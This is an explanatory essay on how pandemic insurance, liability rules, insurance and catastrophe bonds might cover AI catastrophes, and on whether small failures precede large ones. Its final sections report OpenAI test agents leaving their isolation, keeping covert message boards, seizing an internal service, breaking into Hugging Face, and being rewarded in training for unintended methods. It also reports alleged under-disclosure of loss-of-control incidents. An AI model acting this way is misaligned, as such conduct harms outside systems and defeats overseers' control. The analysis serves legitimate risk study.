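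Clarke, who directed the Centre for Disaster Protection, where Meenan also worked, doubts that such decisions come quickly. He writes that over the previous decade, the World Bank's emergency lending window took an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to disburse any money. Donors can also withdraw when countries need them most, as the United States did when it suspended payments to the WHO in 2020. A signed contract backed by collateral doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Clarke accepts that the facility was slow and did little to prepare countries to use the money, but he wanted the World Bank to fix it and objected when it decided not to renew the insurance.

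His argument is a good argument for committing money in advance, but a weaker one for spending it on insurance. The donors could have put their $107.2 million into the cash window, which could pay within days of approval. They would have had less for covid-19, but the $195.84 million made little difference there, since the World Bank planned to spend $160 billion over 15 months, about 800 times as much. They would also have had more for the first weeks of an Ebola outbreak, when a few million dollars can determine how large it becomes.

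### Paying on weaker evidence

An earlier trigger has to rely on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes pay for outbreaks that would have ended by themselves. The Ebola figures suggest that a fund could save money even if most of its payouts went to such outbreaks. If spending $5 million immediately would prevent a month that costs $490 million, the spending breaks even when the chance of such a month is about 1%, or about 2% if early action works half the time.

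Clarke therefore proposes a simpler design that pays out sooner and more often for smaller outbreaks, and accepts that it would need more funding. Meenan also recommends starting with a simple trigger and adding conditions later. He notes that a slightly different path of reported cases could have prevented the covid-19 payout.

Madhav and colleagues describe several ways to pay earlier:

- A policy from African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool of African states, covers Senegal for Ebola-like viruses on the basis of laboratory-confirmed cases. It can pay very early, when counts are also least certain.
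- A fund could pay the neighbors of an infected country before the disease reaches them. This might prevent the most harm, but donors would find it hard to justify while the infected country is still short of money. The World Bank's facility excluded such neighbors.
- Sewage tests could reveal a dangerous virus before hospitals report any patients, although nobody yet has a long enough record to say what level is normal.
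- A committee could release money when the WHO declares an emergency. Insurers find such a trigger hard to price because it depends on judgment, and officials may hesitate if they know that their declaration moves money.

Any insurance trigger based on case counts also affects how countries count cases. A large enough payout gives a country a reason to find its patients, which is good for public health but makes the insurer pay more often than it expected. Countries also have reasons not to report what they find. South Africa, for example, suffered for being the first to report the omicron variant of covid-19. A government near the threshold might also delay strict measures until the payout is secured, although Madhav's group thinks half-hearted measures are more likely than deliberate delay.

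Even a policy with a simple test can pay at the wrong time. In one example, a policy pays after 20 deaths from the Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later, triggering the payout when the outbreak is already over. This looks like a false alarm to the investors, but the country still has to pay for the response that ended the outbreak. A cash window helps with the opposite error, when an outbreak needs funding but doesn't meet the test.

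### Closed businesses and a tennis tournament

Private pandemic insurance mostly pays for losses after they happen, so its main difficulty is the total amount insurers would have to pay. Many businesses carry interruption cover, which replaces lost income when something such as a fire forces them to close. In 2020 governments closed restaurants, shops and theaters, and the owners claimed on these policies.

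Most American courts rejected the claims because the policies required physical loss or damage, which the courts found the virus had not caused. Many policies also excluded viruses, using wording insurers introduced after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Some courts ruled for policyholders, including North Carolina's Supreme Court, which sided with a group of restaurants in 2024.

British policyholders did better. Some of their policies covered closures caused by a disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. Insurers argued that the national lockdown would have happened without the local cases, so those cases had not caused the loss. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in Financial Conduct Authority v Arch (2021). It held that every case in the country was an equal cause of the government's response, so a single case within the radius could be enough to trigger cover. According to the judgment,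 the outcome could affect some 370,000 policyholders. The cover had looked like protection against separate local outbreaks, but insurers received claims from across the country at once.

Few organizations had deliberately bought pandemic cover before covid-19. The best-known exception is the Wimbledon tennis tournament, which reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and received about $141 million when it canceled in 2020. In 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the modeling firm Metabiota launched PathogenRx, a policy for businesses, but hardly any bought it before the pandemic. Companies that had never lost money to an epidemic could easily find better uses for the premium.

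Wimbledon paid $34 million in premiums over 17 years, about 24% of its payout. The rest came from the insurers' other income and capital. They could pay partly because demand for pandemic insurance was low. If every sports event, hotel and restaurant had held the same policy for as long, the insurers would have collected 24 cents for each dollar they owed, and would have had no unaffected customers to supply the rest.

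Summers estimated in October 2020 that the pandemic might cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths, illness and lost income. The catastrophe bond market in late 2026 is worth less than 0.5% of that. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* accepts that corporate claims on this scale would destroy the reinsurance industry, and argues that only the much larger pool of institutional investment could absorb them.

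That pool has a weakness too. The bonds lost value in March 2020 while stock markets were collapsing, although a broker at the 2017 launch had praised pandemic risk as unrelated to investors' other holdings. A manager at Plenum Investments, which had bought some of the bonds, told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded covid-19.

Pandemic losses can't be spread across places, because they occur everywhere at once, but governments can spread them over time by borrowing during the pandemic and collecting taxes for decades afterwards. An insurer can't count on doing the same, because its customers may leave if it raises premiums to recover an old loss. An American bill in 2020 would have made the federal government pay up to $750 billion a year of pandemic business interruption claims above a limit for private insurers, but Congress did not pass it.

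### Cover in 2025 and 2026

Companies can still buy private cover, with restrictions that reflect these limits. Madhav and colleagues describe Munich Re policies that depend on a WHO emergency declaration, government restrictions and proof of the customer's loss, which takes time to assess. Some insurers exclude pandemic influenza, one of the main reasons to want the cover, because it could cause losses everywhere at once. In November 2026, Munich Re and the broker Aon launched a parametric product for clients in Indonesia and the Philippines (Willard, 2026, *Aon and Munich Re launch parametric pandemic solution*).

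Money for containment now comes mainly from public funds. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, started a $500 million fund in 2024 to buy vaccines within days of an emergency declaration. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its board considers emergency grants mainly after a WHO declaration (Pandemic Fund, 2025) and does not have to wait for the outbreak to meet a growth test.

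These arrangements faced an outbreak in May 2026, when a strain of Ebola with no approved vaccine spread in Congo and Uganda. The WHO declared an emergency that month, and by June 2 the Pandemic Fund's board had approved the use of up to $220.6 million, according to allAfrica (2026). The World Bank's *Ebola Response* (2026) lists $243 million in new and existing financing, some of it from projects that countries could redirect without new approval. Both sums are larger than $150 million, the most the old insurance could have paid for Ebola.

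A declaration can also come late. In the Congo outbreak that the bonds failed to cover, the WHO did not declare an international emergency until July 2019, about fifty weeks after the outbreak began.

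## Compensation after the fact: liability and insurance for AI catastrophes

A pandemic fund sets money aside before an outbreak, whereas a court can order whoever caused harm to pay only after someone has suffered it and sued. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. Several proposals for AI rely on that incentive, but it weakens once the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay.

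### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a precaution costs a company $3 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the company would have to pay for all the harm from an accident, the precaution saves it $5 million a year in expected damages, so it buys the precaution even if no regulator requires it.

Now make everything a thousand times larger. The accident would cost $1 trillion, and the precaution costs $3 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that. At a 1% chance it expects to pay $1 billion a year, while the expected harm is $10 billion. The precaution would save it only $500 million in damages, so it doesn't buy it. In general, a company with assets W and a chance p of causing a loss L expects to pay

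p × min(W, L).

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the problem in 1986. Such a company has little reason to buy insurance. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year, but the cover would relieve the company of only $1 billion a year in expected payments. The company also gains nothing from measures that limit the damage unless they bring it below $100 billion. If better containment reduced the loss to $200 billion, the public would save $8 billion a year on average, but the company's expected payments would not change.

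*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites two disasters to show how large losses can be: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and covid-19, which cost an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would pay for one Katrina or less than 1% of the pandemic. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for the money. Its shares would probably also be worth much less after a disaster.

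Harm that is large enough can leave a company unable to pay damages even if it builds up slowly. Johns-Manville, an American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 over illnesses that had taken decades to appear. Sudden harm makes the problem worse because there are no early claims. If $1 trillion of harm arrived at $20 billion a year and the victims could trace it to the company, the company would face its first damages while it could still pay them, and would have a reason to stop.

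### Making it easier to win

Victims usually have to prove that a company was negligent, but under strict liability the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a bill that would apply strict liability to the largest AI developers (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence, and that the law already applies strict liability to blasting and storing explosives.

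The bill would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Courts could count the harm from one event or add it up over twelve months, so a fairly gradual loss could qualify. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. If several large developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

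The bill would help victims win lawsuits, but it would add little to the amount they could collect, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that under any liability rule. Joint liability would increase that amount only if a second large developer was involved.

Strict liability can give a judgment-proof company a weaker incentive to take care than negligence does. Suppose the precaution that halves the 1% risk costs $800 million a year. Under strict liability, it saves the company $500 million in expected damages, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so it saves the full $1 billion and takes the precaution. Shavell found this difference too, but it depends on courts being able to tell whether a company took enough care, which the Future of Life Institute doubts they can do. Geistfeld,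 in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that mainstream theory is biased toward strict liability because it doesn't properly account for insurability.

Friedman warns that the fixed computing threshold can also miss dangerous models once developers learn to build them at a smaller scale. The bill deliberately excludes incidents too small to count as catastrophes, although existing law would still cover those.

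### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, courts should charge it for the risk of one when the same kind of conduct causes a lesser harm that it can pay for. They would do this through punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation for the victim's actual loss.

Let s be the chance that the conduct causes a smaller incident. To make up for the part of the catastrophe that the company could never pay, the punitive award in each such incident has to be

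D = p × (L − W) / s.

For the company in the example, p × (L − W) is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion.

| Chance of a smaller incident | Punitive award needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $18 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion |
| 9% | $100 billion |
| 1% | $900 billion |

Below 9%, the award exceeds the company's value, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The smaller incident must therefore be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe, and more than that if the company is to survive the award. If the catastrophe comes without any smaller incidents, there is no lawsuit in which to charge the company for it. Suddenness therefore defeats this remedy more clearly than the other remedies for judgment-proof companies.

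American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will seldom be constitutional. Under that guideline, an incident that did $100 million of damage would support an award of less than $1 billion, not $30 billion. A judge or jury would have to estimate p and L for an event that never happened, and the two sides' experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred.

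### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident of roughly the kind Weil has in mind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

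California's case against OpenAI is mostly about possible future harm. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public, which would make it a public nuisance under state law (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

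OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The financial penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million violations per defendant, perhaps because many customers saw misleading statements, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

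The request for a court order may matter more than the money, because an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would work even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe. Such an order would still require an incident to start the case, a legal theory that a judge accepts, and enough time before the next incident. California filed its complaint four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit but slow compared with the pace of new model releases.

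The direct victim has less leverage than the state. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed by September, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

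### What insurers cover in 2026

A government could also require AI companies to carry insurance. An insurer adds its own money to what the company can pay in compensation, and it can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, which Weil co-wrote, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. But compulsory insurance only works if insurers are willing to sell it.

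Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation alone could remove a customer's cover. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover was available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90.

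*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of insurers' filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, shows a less uniform market. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes the study as finding that some insurers exclude AI and a few cover it expressly, but the largest group has policies that don't mention it. Customers of that group may be covered, but may have to go to court to find out. The two accounts are compatible, because insurers that are allowed to exclude AI don't necessarily do so, and RAND has no figures on how many have adopted the most common exclusions.

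Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the worry is exaggerated, because existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it and explicit AI coverage will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance in the United States grew from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year. Similar growth seems plausible for errors like a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund, since cyber insurers learned to price data breaches by paying for many of them.

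AI catastrophes have no such record, and ordinary AI claims may be a poor substitute. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 60% were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. Modelers can use weaker hurricanes to help price severe ones, but insurers can learn almost nothing from a copyright claim about the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

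The other obstacle is that losses are correlated. Thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one defect could produce claims from all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. RAND also describes a "legal shock", in which a court ruling makes a common practice unlawful for many companies on the same day. Insurers would then face the liability all at once, even if the practice had been going on for years.

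Insurers also find it hard to assess what they would be covering. A customer knows which model it uses and how closely people check the results, but the insurer usually doesn't. Customers with the riskiest systems then have the most reason to buy cover, and once covered, they have less reason to be careful. Restricted release can keep insurers from evaluating the most capable models at all. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk," according to one analysis that Allen cites.

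The resulting limits are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement it agreed to. Some developers have considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer that the company owns. Allen calls this a partition of the balance sheet, since the money still comes from the same company.

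Anthropic tells prospective shareholders much the same. Its prospectus, filed in October 2026, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But the broker who arranges such cover agrees with the point about insurance.

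Developers' contracts pass many losses on to customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A clinic that paid $50,000 in that time and lost $5 million could recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. Developers protect customers against some copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, fraud or cyberattacks.

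Even if insurers offered more cover, it might not make AI safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would reward safety in their pricing. In a reply published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Cristian Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm under the right conditions. He thinks they are most useful for catastrophes, provided the government designs the insurance requirement well and stops companies from meeting it with captive insurers alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument also gives little support to the present market, which doesn't meet his conditions.

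### Other people's money

Friedman proposes that if the responsible company and its insurers can't pay all the damages, other leading AI companies should cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. He calls this shared residual liability.

With five companies worth $100 billion each, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could in principle collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. But the responsible company would still lose only its own $100 billion. The $3 billion precaution would save it $500 million in expected damages, as before, so the company still wouldn't buy it. The other four would save $2 billion between them, bringing the group's savings to $2.5 billion. That is too little to justify the $3 billion precaution, but it would justify a $2 billion one if the companies could agree on who should pay.

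Friedman's plan therefore depends on companies watching and helping one another. He suggests that they might share safety tools, agree on audits and insure each other, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. Such cooperation could also ease the competition that makes each company reluctant to slow down alone. Since companies might take more risks if others share the cost, he would normally make the responsible company spend all its own money first. He also considers exceptions for a company whose collapse would be dangerous, for example because a less careful rival would buy its technology.

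Another weakness is that Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, which would reward a company for being small but not for being careful. A disaster bad enough to bankrupt one AI company might also ruin the share prices of the others just when they had to pay. Friedman also notes that the plan does nothing unless courts first hold the responsible company liable.

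The nuclear industry has a version of shared liability. Under America's Price–Anderson Act of 1957, a plant's operator buys around $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about anything beyond that. Trout has proposed similar rules for AI, under which the developer alone would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, up to a limit, and would have to insure that liability. He expects insurers to respond as nuclear insurers did, by modeling the risk, inspecting their customers and asking for stricter regulation.

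Allen doubts that the nuclear rules would transfer so easily. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. Officials would struggle to decide which losses belonged to the event and who should pay the first part of each. Reactors also fail more or less independently, so the other operators could usually contribute. Still, $16 billion would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss.

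Governments can pay much more because they can borrow and tax. After terrorist attacks made insurers withdraw, Britain created the reinsurance pool Pool Re in 1993, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Allen recommends something similar for AI. Private insurers would pay first, and the industry would bear losses up to a set amount. Once the government had certified that a catastrophe had occurred, it would cover part of the remaining losses.

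If each layer in the running example paid as much as it could, a $1 trillion loss would divide as follows.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers, at OpenAI's reported limit | $0.3 billion |
| The responsible company | $100 billion |
| Four other AI companies | $400 billion |
| The government | $499.7 billion |

Taxpayers would pay about half even after five of the largest AI companies had lost everything. A government would probably step in much sooner, which would protect victims but reduce deterrence. The American terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance for federal cover, whereas Britain's Pool Re charges its members a premium. Free public cover would give AI companies even less reason to prevent the losses it paid for.

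Trout's other proposal is for the government to cover losses too large for any company to pay, and to charge each developer a yearly fee equal to the expected cost. For the $100 billion company, the fee would be 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would save the company $4.5 billion in fees and $500 million in expected damages. These savings equal the $5 billion of expected harm the precaution prevents, so the company would be willing to spend $3 billion on it.

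This is effectively a tax on risk, and it doesn't depend on anyone collecting after the event. It could deter a company even from risking human extinction, which would leave no humans to sue, as Levine (2025) remarks in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*. But someone has to estimate the risk. If the chance might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the right fee could be from $900 million to $90 billion. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory this encourages people to say what they believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate, and nobody can check those beliefs in time if the event happens once or never.

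### AI catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which would leave investors to estimate the risk. The collateral would be set aside in advance, as it is for hurricane bonds. Regulators could make this cover a condition of a developer's license.

Reti and Weil estimate that a bond would lose 2% of its principal a year on average, and apply a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. They multiply the expected loss by this number and then add the expected loss again:

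2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Investors usually define the multiple as the whole spread divided by expected loss, which makes these multiples 5 to 7. Under that definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 would give a coupon of 8% to 12%. The proposed multiples are more than twice the spring 2026 average for new catastrophe bonds, but similar to those on Beazley's latest cyber bonds. So the coupon is reasonable for a novel risk if the expected loss is 2%. Reti and Weil don't derive that figure from a model, and they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain.

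Reti and Weil then suppose that five developers pay $10 million each. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, that $50 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. This is a normal size for a catastrophe bond, but it would cover at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. Anthropic alone has more than 260 times that much on hand. Bonds this small would mainly insure the developers against losses they could pay themselves, not the larger losses that create the judgment-proof problem. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be no more than 0.5% of the loss.

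Reti and Weil consider the effect on safety at least as important as the money. Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. But a poor rating that doubled a developer's payment would cost it only an extra $10 million a year, and they say the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. The audits and public disclosures that investors would demand might do more for safety than the surcharge.

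The trigger is at least as hard to design as it was for pandemics. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds:

- **Court awards.** The bond pays once a court has ordered damages. This matches the payout to the developer's liability, but victims and investors could wait years.
- **A measured event.** The bond pays if, for example, an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources by itself. Like a parametric hurricane bond, this pays quickly but carries basis risk.
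- **Industry losses.** The bond pays when total losses attributed to AI pass a threshold. Nobody has to decide which company was at fault, but careful developers share the cost of careless ones.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the difficulty of basing payouts on measured events. About 700 agents took part and got into another company's systems, so a trigger based on unauthorized access might have paid out in full for an incident that did little damage. The theft of one dangerous file might do enormous damage without reaching the payout threshold. In either case, the best information would usually come from the developer claiming the payout. Hurricane bonds avoid this problem because the government seeking the payout, such as Jamaica's, doesn't measure the storm's pressure itself.

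Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would reduce mistaken payouts, but it would also lock up investors' money during the lawsuit, so they would want a higher coupon.

Investors may also charge more because, unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall just as the bonds lost money, and most large investors own many of those shares. Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against the shares, but the bet loses money when the shares rise. If a fund held $100 million of AI bonds and bet $50 million against technology shares, a 20% rise in the shares would cost it $10 million, most or all of the bonds' coupon. Investors as a whole cannot escape the loss this way either, because someone has to take the other side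 of each bet.

Finally, Reti and Weil claim that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also refuse because the trigger is unclear, they distrust the sponsor or they already hold too many technology shares. Nor does the price alone show how much investors expect to lose, as Jamaica's bonds illustrate. If investors demand 15% a year, they might expect to lose 5% a year and want three times that, or expect to lose 2% and want 7.5 times that.

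Strong demand would be no more reassuring about extinction, since, as with Caplan's bet, its probability doesn't affect which investment is best.

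## Noticing early: whether small failures come before large ones

A court can make a company pay in advance for a catastrophe only if the same conduct causes a smaller incident first. Insurers and bond investors also need smaller events to learn from before a large one.

A small failure can help people prevent a disaster only if four conditions hold. The two must share a cause, or fixing one will not fix the other. The small failure must happen while there is still time to act. Someone must recognize it as a warning, and someone with the power to act on it must do so. If each condition holds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have been met, all four hold only about 41% of the time.

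### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

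In 1976 the American government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can use. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

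The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because people choose whether to send them. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may be more willing to admit it. Aviation also benefits from a degree of repetition that few other fields share. Airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes millions of times a year, so a mistake that could kill people tends to happen harmlessly many times first.

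### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems show signs of trouble before anything fails. A lake can stay clear for years while fertilizer washes into it, then turn murky within a season. As such a system approaches its tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model, x is the distance from equilibrium and

dx/dt = −kx + random shocks of strength s.

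Here k is the speed of recovery. The correlation between two measurements taken a time Δ apart is exp(−kΔ), and the variance of x is s²/(2k). If k falls from 1 to 0.1 per year, the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance rises tenfold. Ecologists who gradually added predatory fish to a lake saw such signs more than a year before its food web finished changing.

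The signs don't always appear before a system tips. One large shock can push a system past its tipping point while k is still high, and a rapid change may leave too few measurements to show a trend. False alarms also occur, because variance rises when the shocks get stronger or the instruments change. Suppose the signs appear in 80% of systems that are about to tip and 10% of those that are not, and that 2% of systems are about to tip. Out of 1,000 systems, 16 would give a true alarm and 98 a false one, so only 14% of the alarms would be real. Researchers who study only past collapses will miss the false alarms, because those systems did not collapse.

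Even a real warning sign may not show how much time is left. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries heat northward, would collapse between 2025 and 2095. A year later, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for more of the uncertainty in the data and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

### Challenger and Columbia

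NASA had years of warning before each of its two space shuttle losses. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, partly because cold had stiffened them. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

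Part of the problem was that people compared only the flights that had O-ring damage. Some of those had been warm and some cold, so temperature seemed not to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300.

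Every safe return also made the damage look more acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Seven flights had returned safely with damaged O-rings, but the method for calculating an upper bound from a clean record still allows up to a 35% chance that such damage destroys the shuttle.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA kept flying while it studied the problem. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while the crew was in orbit, but managers did not get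 them.

Smaller failures with the same cause came well before both disasters, and engineers recorded them. Each loss was sudden for the crew and the public, but engineers had watched the hazard for years. They lacked the authority to stop the flights, and the managers who had it saw the hazard as a maintenance problem.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the incident behind California's lawsuit, also had precursors. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work on a task by themselves, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

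| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to agents in a security test and decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an internal service fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and tighten access |
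| July 7 | The security tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, makes it public |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had a first sign more than six weeks before the break-in and an alarm two weeks before it. The earlier behavior had much the same cause. In May, agents that could not complete their tasks looked for help outside their test environment, and in July many of the agents involved again had impossible tasks. But when the leaders in charge of incident response dealt with the July 5 failure, they did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered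 an earlier response".

The small failures may also have helped cause the large one. Some of the agents that set up a new message board in July ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. Unlike an O-ring, a model in training can learn from its earlier failures, so a developer that leaves a small failure in place may be teaching the model to repeat it.

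The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated program would score their work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and did not cover the events of May. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes in the text.

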